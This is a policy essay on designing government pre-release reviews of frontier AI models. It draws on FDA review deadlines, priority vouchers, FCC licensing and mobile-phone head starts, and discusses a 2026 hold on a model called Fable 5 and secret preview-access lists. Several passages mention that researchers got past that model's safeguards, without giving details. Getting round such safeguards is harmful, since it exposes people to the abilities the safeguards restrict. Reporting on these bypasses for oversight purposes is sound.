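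Cohen and colleagues found that nearly 19 per cent of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the monthly average for the rest of the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. As far as they know, none of these countries formally judges regulators on their output at the end of the year. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Officials apparently hurry to finish pending work even when nobody has set a deadline, so abolishing review deadlines would not end the rush.

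Faster reviews also have benefits that these safety counts leave out. Patients get useful drugs sooner, and Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, found that companies develop fewer drugs for diseases where FDA reviews are slower. Cohen and colleagues accept that hastier reviews could help the public if regulators are normally too cautious. They suggest giving drugs approved in busy periods a second look before final clearance, which would target the approvals most likely to contain mistakes without slowing other applications.

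### Buying a place in the queue

In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher to reward companies that develop drugs for neglected tropical diseases, and later extended it to rare childhood diseases. A company that wins approval for such a drug receives a voucher, which entitles its holder to a priority review of any other drug. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it.

BioMarin made the first voucher sale in 2014, for $67.5m, to Sanofi and Regeneron, partners who were behind Amgen in a race to launch a new type of cholesterol drug. Amgen applied for approval of Repatha in August 2014 and had a standard review. The partners applied for Praluent about three months later and used the voucher. The FDA approved Praluent on July 24, 2015, and Repatha on August 27, so the voucher turned a three-month lag into a 34-day lead. Repatha still outsold Praluent, which fits Cha and Yu's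 finding about short leads.

AbbVie paid $350m for a voucher in 2015, and prices then settled at around $100m for several years as more vouchers came on the market. Citeline's *The Shrinking Value Of Best-In-Class And First-In-Class Drugs* attributes the voucher market to the belief that a drug must be first or best in its class and argues this belief is out of date.

A priority review saves about four months, so at these prices buyers paid roughly $0.8m to $2.9m for each day saved. Anthropic's estimated direct loss on Fable 5 was $6m to $17m a day. The comparison is loose because a voucher buyer's drug can still be rejected, while Fable 5 was already on sale. But it suggests that labs would pay a great deal for an earlier review slot. If the government sold such slots, the richest lab could keep buying them, and with a fixed number of reviewers every other lab would wait longer.

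### Ties, and objections from rivals

The first generic drug maker to challenge the patents on a brand-name drug earns 180 days during which the FDA may not approve generic versions from later challengers. This period is valuable because customers switch to generics quickly. *Does the first generic exclusivity system provide an economic incentive* cites research showing that American generics took 66 per cent of the market, on average, in the first year after the first generic arrived.

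Because the first company to file won 180 days of exclusivity, companies sent people to camp outside an FDA building, in some cases for weeks. In 2003 the FDA decided that every company filing on the first day would share the 180 days, and Congress wrote the rule into law that year. Companies no longer gain from arriving an hour early. Congress also made it possible for first filers to forfeit the exclusive period if they do not launch, because their delay had blocked everyone behind them.

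An AI gate that reviewed models strictly in order of submission would invite the same behaviour. Treating submissions from the same day or week as a tie would remove most of the reward for submitting slightly earlier, although officials would still have to examine them together or choose which to examine first. A lab that reserves a slot and isn't ready when it comes up should lose that slot.

Rivals can also slow an approval by raising objections. Anyone may send the FDA a "citizen petition", and brand-name companies have used them to question the safety or equivalence of generics that were close to approval. The agency had to study each petition, and the brand kept its monopoly in the meantime. In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must now certify when they learned of the problem,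 disclose who is paying them and include evidence unfavourable to their case. The FDA must answer within 150 days, a limit that was 180 days until 2012.

Officials applied no such rules to the calls about Fable 5 in June, and most of the companies that called are still unnamed. Similar rules for AI would let a competitor report a safeguard failure at any time, but the competitor would have to report it in writing, declare its interest and send the developer a copy. Officials could still act within hours in an emergency if they recorded why waiting would endanger the public.

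### Who gets the faster reviews

Carpenter had earlier studied the review times of 450 drugs that the FDA considered between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were shorter when the richest patient group for a disease had more money and when the disease received more press coverage. In later work, he and his co-authors found that the first drugs for a disease were approved faster than those that followed. They argue that this can happen even if officials don't want to protect any company. Patients press harder for the first drug than for the fourth, so the agency gains less by hurrying the later ones.

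Unequal waits therefore don't prove favouritism. A reviewer of AI models might move quickly on one that gives defenders a new ability and take longer over the next lab's equivalent, which would extend the first lab's lead. The opposite happened in June, when Anthropic went first and had the harder time. Carpenter could detect these patterns only because the FDA's dates were available. Nobody can do the same for AI models while their submission and decision dates stay private.

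The FDA's newest program for faster review relies much more on official discretion. In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, with which the FDA promises a decision in one or two months. Companies cannot buy these vouchers, because the agency chooses recipients by how well they serve national priorities, such as meeting a public health need, making drugs in the United States or lowering prices. In November 2025 the FDA awarded vouchers for obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk the same day the White House announced pricing deals with both companies.

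Critics object that Congress never authorised the programme, that its criteria are loose enough to reward political cooperation, and that reviewers can't examine an application properly so quickly. The FDA replies that companies submit much of the material in advance, that a team of specialists meets to consider it, and that the agency can take longer if the evidence is incomplete. Early submission is a reasonable way to save time, and any company could benefit from it. The choice of recipients is harder to defend as neutral. A promise to lower prices may be good for patients, but it doesn't change how long reviewers need to judge a drug's safety. If an AI reviewer offered quicker decisions to labs that built data centres at home or signed a government contract, labs with equally risky models would wait different lengths of time.

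### What carries over to AI models

The FDA's time goals would be far too slow for frontier AI labs. If frontier models lose market share at the rate Zhang and colleagues found, one that waited ten months would go on sale with less than a tenth of the share it could have had. Small differences in waiting time also matter more for AI models than for drugs. Cha and Yu measured market share over ten years, so their one-year gap is a tenth of that period. A tenth of a 90-day period at the top of the AI market is nine days, and Anthropic's planned lead over GPT-5.6 was 17 days. This scaling probably overstates the lasting advantage, since many customers can change models in a day, whereas doctors tend to keep prescribing what they know.

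AI reviewers can work faster because they don't have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, as researchers running a drug trial do. A testing centre can run a model thousands of times in a few days, and it can start on an early version while the lab is still finishing the model. But a drug trial measures the outcome the regulator cares about, such as healed ulcers, while a benchmark score only suggests how much harm a model might enable. A quick AI review may therefore leave more room for dispute, and a longer one would not necessarily settle it.

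Labs also have no equivalent of the patent extension, which gives a drug company back some of the time it loses to review. No law stops a rival from releasing an equally good model next month, so a lab can't recover a week it would have spent leading the market. However, mistaken approvals are easier to correct than in medicine unless the model is open-weight, so a longer review is easier to justify for open-weight models.

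### What should happen when the clock runs out?

Under a 1938 US law, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the safety data and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961. Congress changed the law in 1962, and a new drug now needs the FDA's explicit approval, however long that takes.

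OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would return to something like the older default. The government would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could release without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when reviewers were most overloaded. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

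If a missed deadline means release, a lab gains by submitting late or sending disorganised material. If it means the hold continues, officials can refuse a model without giving a reason, and a competitor profits from every extra day. Khan's extension reduces both problems if the law allows only one and fixes its length. A rule might give reviewers 14 days, plus one seven-day extension if they state in writing what they still need to test. After 21 days they would have to clear the model, clear it with conditions or refuse it with reasons.

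A rule must still cover cases where reviewers do nothing. If the model runs on the lab's own computers, releasing it is a tolerable default, because officials could finish the tests afterward and ask for a recall. For an open-weight model, the hold should continue while a senior official takes over the decision. This would treat the two kinds of model differently because of their different risks.

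The rules for when a review clock starts need as much care as the rules for when it ends. Kelsey's tactic saved many children from harm, but a reviewer with worse motives could use it to hold any product indefinitely. A published checklist of what a lab must submit, and a deadline of a day or two for the reviewer to say whether anything is missing, would make that harder. The 30-day cap on government access in Executive Order 14409 provides neither.

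The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which concerns the writing of regulations, describes tools for making agencies punctual, ranging from nonbinding time frames to hard deadlines with penalties for missing them. The FDA's goals fall between the two, and the money attached to them seems to have been enough to change the agency's behaviour. Deadlines for reviewing AI models could work similarly, with a published target, a public count of missed deadlines and some consequence for the testing centre's budget. Refunding the fee to a lab that waited too long would be a better penalty than a budget cut, which would leave an overloaded centre with even fewer reviewers.

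### Paying for enough reviewers

The user-fee law set deadlines and funded staff to meet them. Staff at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to Carpenter and colleagues, and by 2008 company fees covered about half of the $680m the agency spent reviewing new drugs. In a separate 2003 study, Carpenter and other co-authors found that reviews became faster as the staff grew, whether fees or taxes funded the growth.

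A small testing centre can create long queues even when it has enough capacity on paper. Suppose labs submit 20 models a year at random times, and one team needs 13 days to review each. The team is busy about 71 per cent of the year, but standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 16 days before a review starts. A second team would cut this to about one day. Labs often time launches in response to each other, so real submissions would cluster and the waits would be longer. With two teams, each would be idle for most of the year, but that spare capacity would reduce how much one lab's submission delays another's.

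The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI's budget is $69m a year short of what its work requires, so CAISI is far from having spare capacity. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100m a year, and argues that the cost of running tests is a smaller obstacle than hiring scarce experts and building classified computing systems. Faster hiring rules would not close the pay gap with the labs. Many qualified candidates would come from the labs, so they would need to stay out of decisions about their former employers and those employers' rivals.

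User fees could cover the $69m annual shortfall. Split equally among five labs, that is about $14m each a year. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic lost roughly that much in one to two and a half days of a hold on Fable 5. An equal split would be unfair to a smaller lab, so the fee should rise with AI revenue.

Fees can also give companies influence over their reviewer. The FDA negotiates its review goals with the drug industry every five years, when Congress renews the fee law. With only about five companies paying, each would have more influence over an AI reviewer than a typical drug maker has over the FDA. Congress could limit that influence by setting the fees and review deadlines itself, and by charging labs the same amount whether reviewers clear or refuse their models.

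## Should rival models be decided at the same time?

With enough staff, a testing centre could examine several labs' models at the same time, but it would still have to choose whether to announce each decision when it is ready or all of them together. American radio regulators have faced a similar choice since the 1940s, because two nearby stations can't broadcast on the same frequency.

### Two applicants for one frequency

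In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses use of the airwaves, for permission to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Two months later Ashbacker Radio asked to move its station in nearby Muskegon to the same frequency. The FCC concluded that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". In June it approved Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, ordered a hearing on Ashbacker's.

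In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the FCC had given Fetzer a frequency before holding a hearing on Ashbacker's competing application. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority agreed with Ashbacker that a hearing at that point was nearly worthless. The FCC had argued that it could still change or revoke Fetzer's licence later, but the majority answered that Ashbacker would then have to displace an established broadcaster, which is harder than winning a vacant frequency. The majority held that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC can't grant one without a hearing for both.

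Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, presumed that the FCC had compared both applications on paper, found Fetzer's clearly better and wanted listeners to have the new station as soon as possible. The majority replied that the FCC had not found the need too urgent to wait for a hearing. It also noted that the FCC apparently had no deadline for rival applications. A right to a joint hearing needs such a deadline, because otherwise a new applicant could turn up just before each decision and force another comparison.

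### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

For decades the FCC chose between rival applicants in trial-like comparative hearings, where each argued that it would serve the public better. The criteria were vague, so influence could matter as much as evidence. Commissioner Richard Mack resigned in 1958 after a congressional inquiry found that he had taken money from a friend who was lobbying for an applicant for a Miami television channel.

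Hearings were also slow. In Pittsburgh, where three companies wanted the same mobile phone licence, the FCC was still dealing with objections to the hearing judge's choice in February 1984, about 20 months after companies had filed for the largest markets. In his *Concurring Statement*, Commissioner Quello (1984) supported the judge's choice but acknowledged that comparisons between applicants had limits.

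The economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that officials didn't need to judge who deserved a frequency. Land is scarce too, and it is allocated by price. If the government defined the right to use a frequency and sold it, the buyer who valued it most would get it.

In 1981 Congress let the FCC award licences by lottery, and the FCC did so for most mobile phone markets. Lotteries left little to lobby for, but anyone could win, so the FCC received hundreds of thousands of applications. Many came from people who had no plan to run a phone company and hoped to resell the licence. In 1993 Congress allowed auctions, but only for new licences and only where granting one application meant refusing another.

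According to FCC figures in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, licences took an average of 720 days from application to award through hearings, 412 through lotteries and 233 through auctions. The FCC was reporting on its own programme and had used the three methods for different services in different years, so the method can't explain the whole gap. But the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, also found auctions faster and cheaper than either alternative. However, NextWave won licences at auction in 1996 with bids of about $4.7bn, went bankrupt in 1998 and left most of the frequencies unused for years while it fought the FCC in court.

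### How satellite operators share a filing round

The FCC still groups rivals that want to run fleets of moving satellites, such as SpaceX's Starlink, on the same frequencies. Under the method it used until this year, the first application for a band started a "processing round", and other companies had until a cut-off date to join. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026) explains that operators in the same round generally had equal rights to the spectrum, and later ones had to work around them. The FCC opened two such rounds on June 5, 2026, and gave new applicants until July 6 to file, according to Exterra JSC's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* (2026).

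Seven weeks later the FCC replaced this system. In *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), it concedes that the old rounds were too slow and unpredictable and that it had regularly waived them. Short windows had also failed to discourage speculative applications, since a company facing a deadline may file in case it gets no other chance.

The new rounds open every January 1 and close on October 31, so operators can plan for them. An operator that chooses to join must post a $10m bond, which shrinks as it launches satellites, so reserving a place without using it is expensive. A major change to an application resets its filing date unless the change resolves frequency conflicts without creating new ones. A regulator reviewing AI models could copy this rule, letting a lab strengthen a model's safeguards without losing its place but treating a more capable version as a new submission.

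The FCC had proposed assigning each operator to a round by the date the agency approved its application. Operators objected that rivals would then file complaints to push each other into a later round, and the agency kept the filing date instead. Competitors have the same incentive to cause delays wherever they gain from a slow decision, as they did when the government recalled Fable 5.

The FCC doesn't have to decide every application in a satellite round at the same time. An operator that files in the 2027 round and gets approval in 2028 loses some months of service but keeps the same claim to spectrum as the others in that round. AI labs have no lasting claim of this kind, so their release dates matter much more.

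### What head starts did in mobile telephony

Mobile telephony offers better evidence on release dates. In 1981 the FCC decided to issue two mobile phone licences in each American city and reserved one for the local telephone company. That company often had no rival applicant, while other companies had to compete for the second licence. The FCC knew that telephone companies would therefore usually launch first, but it judged that the public's need for service outweighed the harm to competition.

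It did offer the later entrant two protections, which the D.C. Circuit's *MCI Cellular Telephone Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984) describes. A rival could ask the FCC to delay the telephone company's launch, but the rival bore a "heavy burden" of proof, and the delay could never exceed six months. The telephone company also had to let competitors resell its service, so they could start signing up customers before they had their own networks.

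In Phoenix, the telephone company NewVector received its construction permit in January 1983 and launched in August 1984. Its rival, Metro Mobile, unsuccessfully asked the FCC to delay the launch. Metro Mobile received its own permit in October 1984 and opened its network in March 1986, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Metro Mobile CTS v. Newvector Communications, Inc* (1987). The dates suggest that almost all of the gap came from the licensing process, because Metro Mobile received its permit 21 months after NewVector but then took only about 17 months to launch, compared with NewVector's 19. The court, however, put the head start at 17 months and said that its length depended mainly on how fast Metro Mobile built.

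The head start seems to have done limited damage. When it ended, only 6,849 people in Phoenix used mobile phones, 3.8 per cent of the number that the market could support, so almost all potential customers had yet to choose a supplier. Metro Mobile had been reselling NewVector's service during the head start and had won a large county contract by underbidding NewVector. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ruled that NewVector never had monopoly power, but that is a demanding legal standard, and a company can take many sales from a rival without meeting it.

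Later entrants in Europe were less fortunate. Bijwaard, Janssen and Maasland (2005), in *Early Mover Advantages*, followed mobile operators in 16 countries. Governments decided when to sell new licences, so an operator's entry date was not mainly its own choice, which makes the effect of timing easier to isolate. They estimated the share of customers that an entrant would eventually reach:

| Conditions when the new operator launches | Its eventual market share |
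|---|---|
| 10% of the population already has a mobile phone | 19.8% |
| 70% already has one | 5.3% |
| One established operator (30% have phones) | 34% |
| Three established operators (30% have phones) | 15.4% |

The first two rows assume the same level of competition as the last. Delay did most harm once other operators had signed up most customers, because people with a phone were reluctant to switch. They had contracts of a year or two, and for a long time switching meant giving up their number. In otherwise identical circumstances, a new operator would reach a market share of about 21 per cent in a country like Austria and 9 per cent in one like Sweden. Bijwaard and colleagues suggest that regulators' differing protection for entrants may explain the difference, though they did not measure that protection.

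Early leads in the mobile industry also weakened over time. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2015) studied 65 mobile companies in 19 European markets and found that major changes in technology reduced the pioneers' market share and profits. *Declining first-mover advantage in mobile telecommunications markets* reports that the advantage shrank across 27 richer countries between 1998 and 2009.

### Approving one model does not rule out another

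The Supreme Court required Fetzer's and Ashbacker's applications to be heard together because the two could not both have 1230 kilocycles. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because any number of labs can sell models at the same time, and approving Anthropic's model doesn't prevent OpenAI from selling its own. The case for an auction doesn't apply either, since an auction is a way to pick one winner. The argument for deciding on rival models together has to rest on the sales a lab loses while its rival has a head start.

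Those sales are worth a lot of money, but the mobile phone evidence suggests that the lasting damage would usually be modest, because leads in AI are short and many customers can switch easily. A long head start would do more lasting damage if it came while large firms were signing multi-year contracts, since those customers would be as hard to win back as phone subscribers were.

Two models can still exclude each other temporarily if they need the same limited resource. For example, a testing centre with only one team cannot review two labs' models at once.

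### Three labs and three rules

Suppose labs A, B and C submit comparable models on days 0, 10 and 40, and a review takes 30 days. Under the first rule in the table, the centre has enough staff to start each review on the day a model arrives. Under the second, one team reviews the models one at a time, in the order they arrive. Under the third, the centre accepts submissions until day 40, then reviews them together and announces every decision on day 70.

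| Rule | A on sale | B on sale | C on sale | A's lead over B | Total days the three models wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviews, started on arrival | Day 30 | Day 40 | Day 70 | 10 days | 90 |
| One team, in order | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days | 130 |
| Window closing on day 40 | Day 70 | Day 70 | Day 70 | None | 160 |

When each review starts as soon as a model is submitted, every lab keeps its lead. Lab A finished ten days before lab B, so its model goes on sale ten days earlier. If A earns an extra $6m for each day that B's model isn't available, that lead is worth $60m, and each further day is worth another $6m.

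With one team, A's lead triples and is worth $180m, although A did nothing more to earn it. Submitting a day after a rival can delay a lab's decision by the length of a whole review, so labs would have a strong reason to submit before their safety work is complete.

Under the window, A gains nothing by finishing 40 days before C. The best argument for a common date is that A could spend those 40 days on more safety tests without falling behind. But the pressure to rush would return at the deadline. If windows closed every 40 days, a lab that submitted on day 41 would launch on day 110, 40 days after the labs that met the deadline, so labs that were nearly ready would again submit unfinished models.

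Shorter windows reduce both effects. If the centre closed a window every seven days and had enough staff to start each group immediately, the three models would go on sale on days 37, 44 and 72, close to the natural gaps. But with that many staff it wouldn't need windows. A centre with only one team can't solve the problem by splitting the team's time between models. If two models arrive together and each gets half the team's time, both finish on day 60. Reviewed one after the other, they would finish on days 30 and 60, so splitting the time delays the first lab by 30 days and doesn't help the second. Only adding a second team would let any lab launch earlier.

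### What a common date costs

A common date makes customers wait for models that reviewers could already have cleared. In the example, A's model could have gone on sale on day 30, but its customers wait another 40 days so that C can catch up. The FCC rejected this kind of delay in the 1980s. Before mobile networks arrived, people in New York City could wait many years for a car telephone, according to the National Academies Press, and the FCC decided that holding back the first network would hurt the public more than the head start would. It put the burden of proof on the company asking for a delay. A lab that wants officials to hold back a rival's model for the sake of fairness should carry the same burden.

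Labs outside the window would also gain, as foreign and open-weight suppliers do whenever American labs wait. In the example, a foreign lab with a comparable model ready on day 30 could sell it for 40 days without competition from A or B.

A deal between labs on when to launch would also be an obvious antitrust target, since American law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If officials set the date under a published rule, the labs make no such deal. The risk is greater under a voluntary framework, where labs might settle a date in a meeting with officials. The signatories of the September accord already plan to meet regularly.

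The Phoenix case suggests how a court might see this. NewVector escaped Metro Mobile's complaint about its prices partly because Arizona had a clear policy of regulating those prices and supervised them. The court refused to extend that protection to five other complaints because it had no evidence that the state's regulator would cover them. The doctrine applies to state regulation, and federal schemes come under different rules. But labs that relied on an unpublished federal framework would have a similar difficulty, since they couldn't point to a public rule that fixed the date. They would be safer if they never discussed launch dates with each other and officials kept each lab's submission date confidential until the decision.

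Finally, releasing models one at a time lets reviewers learn from each release before deciding on the next. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch. If A's model had a similar weakness, officials would probably know about it before they decided on B's. With a common release date, customers would receive all three models with the weakness on the same day.

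### The same test at the same time

A government can treat rivals equally without making them launch at the same time. Officials would start reviewing each model when it arrives and release it when it passes. Models of similar ability would get the same test. If officials changed the test or discovered a new danger, they would also check comparable models already on sale. Any new restriction would apply to all of them on the same day.

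Suppose each of the three labs' reviews starts when its model arrives. On day 70, as testers finish reviewing C's model, they find a new way past its safeguards, and C needs ten days to fix it. If officials hold only C's model, it launches on day 80, while A and B keep selling models that may have the same weakness. Under the middle course, testers immediately try the technique on A's and B's models. If it works on all three, all three labs must block the dangerous function that day and may restore it when they have a fix. C can then launch on day 70 with the function blocked, like its rivals. Blocking one function would also spare A's and B's customers a full recall.

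If officials give models already on sale a few weeks to comply because customers depend on them, the grace period should be short and the reason public, since each day extends the incumbents' head start. Clearances should also warn labs that restrictions may follow. When the FCC granted AT&T's mobile subsidiary its construction permit, it warned that it might delay the launch by up to six months, and the D.C. Circuit considered that warning enough to defeat any later complaint about the condition. An AI clearance could state that it is subject to any restriction officials later place on comparable models.

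On June 12, a rule like this would have required officials to try Amazon's technique on other labs' models before or when they restricted Fable 5. If they had confirmed Anthropic's claim that weaker models could match Fable 5's behaviour, they would have had to restrict those models too or produce evidence that the behaviour was more dangerous in Fable 5.

The middle course requires a workable definition of "comparable", such as a band of scores on a shared test, and staff who can run a new test on a dozen models within days. It would also give a lab less reason to report a weakness in a rival's model if the same technique worked on its own, because officials would restrict both. That discourages malicious reports but could also discourage honest ones. Officials could reduce this risk by accepting reports confidentially and promising not to punish a lab for a weakness it reports in its own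 product.

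## Who should have access while a model is under review?

Officials can distort competition by choosing who may use a model during its review, even if they test every lab's model in the same way. A hold often still lets some customers use the model. Under Executive Order 14409, a covered model goes to trusted partners before its general release. This reduces the lab's loss from the hold because it can already serve some customers, but it also affects competition between businesses that have the model and those that don't.

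Legion LegalTech, a small American company that sells drafting software to litigators, lost access to Fable 5 on June 12. Its founder was using the model on four large projects at the time, according to his sworn statement for a lawsuit, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026). Two weeks later the government reportedly let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Rothrock had no way to apply, and he still doesn't know how officials chose the organisations or whether his competitors were among them. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, so it mainly lost development time. He says changing models partway through a project sets the work back by weeks.

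### From the labs' lists to the government's

Labs have staged their releases since at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in phases and shared it with selected partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. By 2026 labs were using staged releases to control who could use their models' hacking abilities. Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar group called Daybreak. In April OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model for approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). The labs often gave access to their major business customers, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

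OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI was milder in public, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman wrote it for the people who had to run the preview.

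On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs. Three days later CNBC reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The White House replied that companies alone decide how widely to release a model, as it had when accused of licensing models. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) described only the work on software flaws and did not mention choosing a model's customers. It also did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

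Stronger evidence of government approval emerged in October, when a lawsuit led the government to list records it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of that list by the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports 28 messages to AI labs dated between June 25 and September 17. The messages name trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. Officials took the names from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office.

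So it seems the labs proposed names and officials cleared them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies alone decide the scope of a release. The list doesn't show how often officials rejected a name. It also contains no record described as Gold Eagle's terms of participation, so CNBC's source may have been right about the approvals but wrong about which programme they came under.

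| Preview | Who chose the partners | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April | Anthropic, with officials approving some later additions | 12 organisations, then about 40 more, then 111 that officials approved and about 50 that Anthropic added |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced in April | OpenAI | Not public |
| Mythos 5, June 26 to 30 | The government | About 100 |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | The government, customer by customer | About 20 |
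| Other clearances, up to September 17 | Officials, from the labs' customer lists | Not public |

### Partners with several interests at once

Some partners are also the lab's distributors, investors or competitors. Amazon is the clearest case because it was all three for Anthropic, and its report of a bypass led to the June recall. Two weeks later, Amazon's Bedrock, a platform that sells access to AI models, was one of the routes into the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Quartz (2026).

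A distributor with early access can sign up customers before other cloud companies can offer the model. An investor learns how good a product is before the public does, which matters more now that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing to sell shares. A rival developer can bring its own launch forward or cut its prices before the new model arrives. No public evidence shows that Amazon did any of these things, but outsiders can't rule them out for other partners because the partner lists are secret.

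Keeping such companies out would also make flaws harder to find. Amazon's researchers found a weakness that Anthropic had missed, partly because Amazon builds models itself. A rival has the skill to find flaws and a reason to look hard for them.

### Defenders first, but which defenders?

The main argument for a preview is that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the model. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that banks, utilities and hospitals could use a model like Mythos to find and patch flaws that criminals might otherwise use to freeze payments or shut hospitals down. People without access can benefit too, because when the maintainer of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer.

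By that logic, the first partners should be those whose repairs protect the most other people. Customer lists are a poor way to find them. A volunteer who maintains code that thousands of companies rely on may not be a customer of any lab, in which case no lab would have a reason to submit her name. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing the government, complains that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners (*Complaint*, 2026). Gold Eagle may help some of them, since the White House says open-source groups helped build it. They would receive reports of flaws other people had found, but they could not run the model on code nobody else had checked.

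Altman told his staff that customer-by-customer approval was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported. OpenAI objected publicly that the process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The objection is sound, because the preview included only about 20 organisations and nearly every hospital and utility in the country had to wait along with the attackers. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to object, since every excluded customer was a lost or delayed sale, and it restricts its own security models to users it approves.

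Officials know things that labs don't. They suspected one Glasswing member of ties to China, for example, which a lab may have no way of discovering. But officials can reward a company for its politics, and a firm they reject may never learn that anyone considered it. Labs are biased too, towards the customers who spend the most. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. A reasonable division of work would let labs and applicants propose partners, and let officials remove a name only for a security reason they put in writing.

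### Who may read the rules?

Outsiders cannot check whether a choice of partners follows the rules if only the participants have seen those rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the White House's AI framework is a seven-page document dated July 31, the day before the deadline in Trump's order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that White House staff went through the document with invited companies on August 4, and that only those taking part in the process would get the details.

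Accounts of who attended differ. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Semafor, a news site, reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source AI companies from their conversations (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Both accounts can be true if officials included a few small companies but excluded most.

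It is also unclear how much the open-source developers missed. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026, Protect Democracy) describes the framework as covering certain models whose code is not public. If so, many open-source developers may face no review under it. But they can't confirm this, and sources told Axios that open-source models came up at the August meetings.

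Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that sharing the rules with only the largest companies put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage, and that it could entrench the largest companies' models and help those companies capture their regulator. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

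Protect Democracy had requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on September 1. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, Gold Eagle's terms, the documents naming the partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

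The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its October 30 reply, it withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages) and said it could not separate out any part for release. It cited national security for the framework and the partner messages, and claimed that the messages also contained confidential business information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

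The national security exemption that the government claimed applies only to properly classified records. But in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified, telling reporters that this did not oblige the White House to broadcast it to everyone. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. Either way, the public has only the government's word that nothing in the seven pages of procedure can be safely released.

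### What can stay secret

Secret questions make the benchmark harder for labs to game and keep attackers from learning which techniques the government considers most dangerous. Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, but not the benchmark or the thresholds.

The reasons for secrecy mostly don't apply to the review procedure. Knowing how many days a test takes, what to submit or which official decides doesn't help a lab cheat. The EU's AI Office can also demand information from labs and evaluate their models, but RUSI points out that it does so under a published law. Officials might still reasonably black out where testers keep an unreleased model or how they guard it.

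Publishing the names of partner organisations during a preview would show hackers whom to attack to reach the model. This reason for secrecy no longer applies after general release, because anyone can then buy access. Officials could publish the number of partners in each industry when the preview starts and their names when it ends, unless naming an organisation would reveal a flaw that it had not yet fixed.

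### Why secrecy and fixed costs favour large firms

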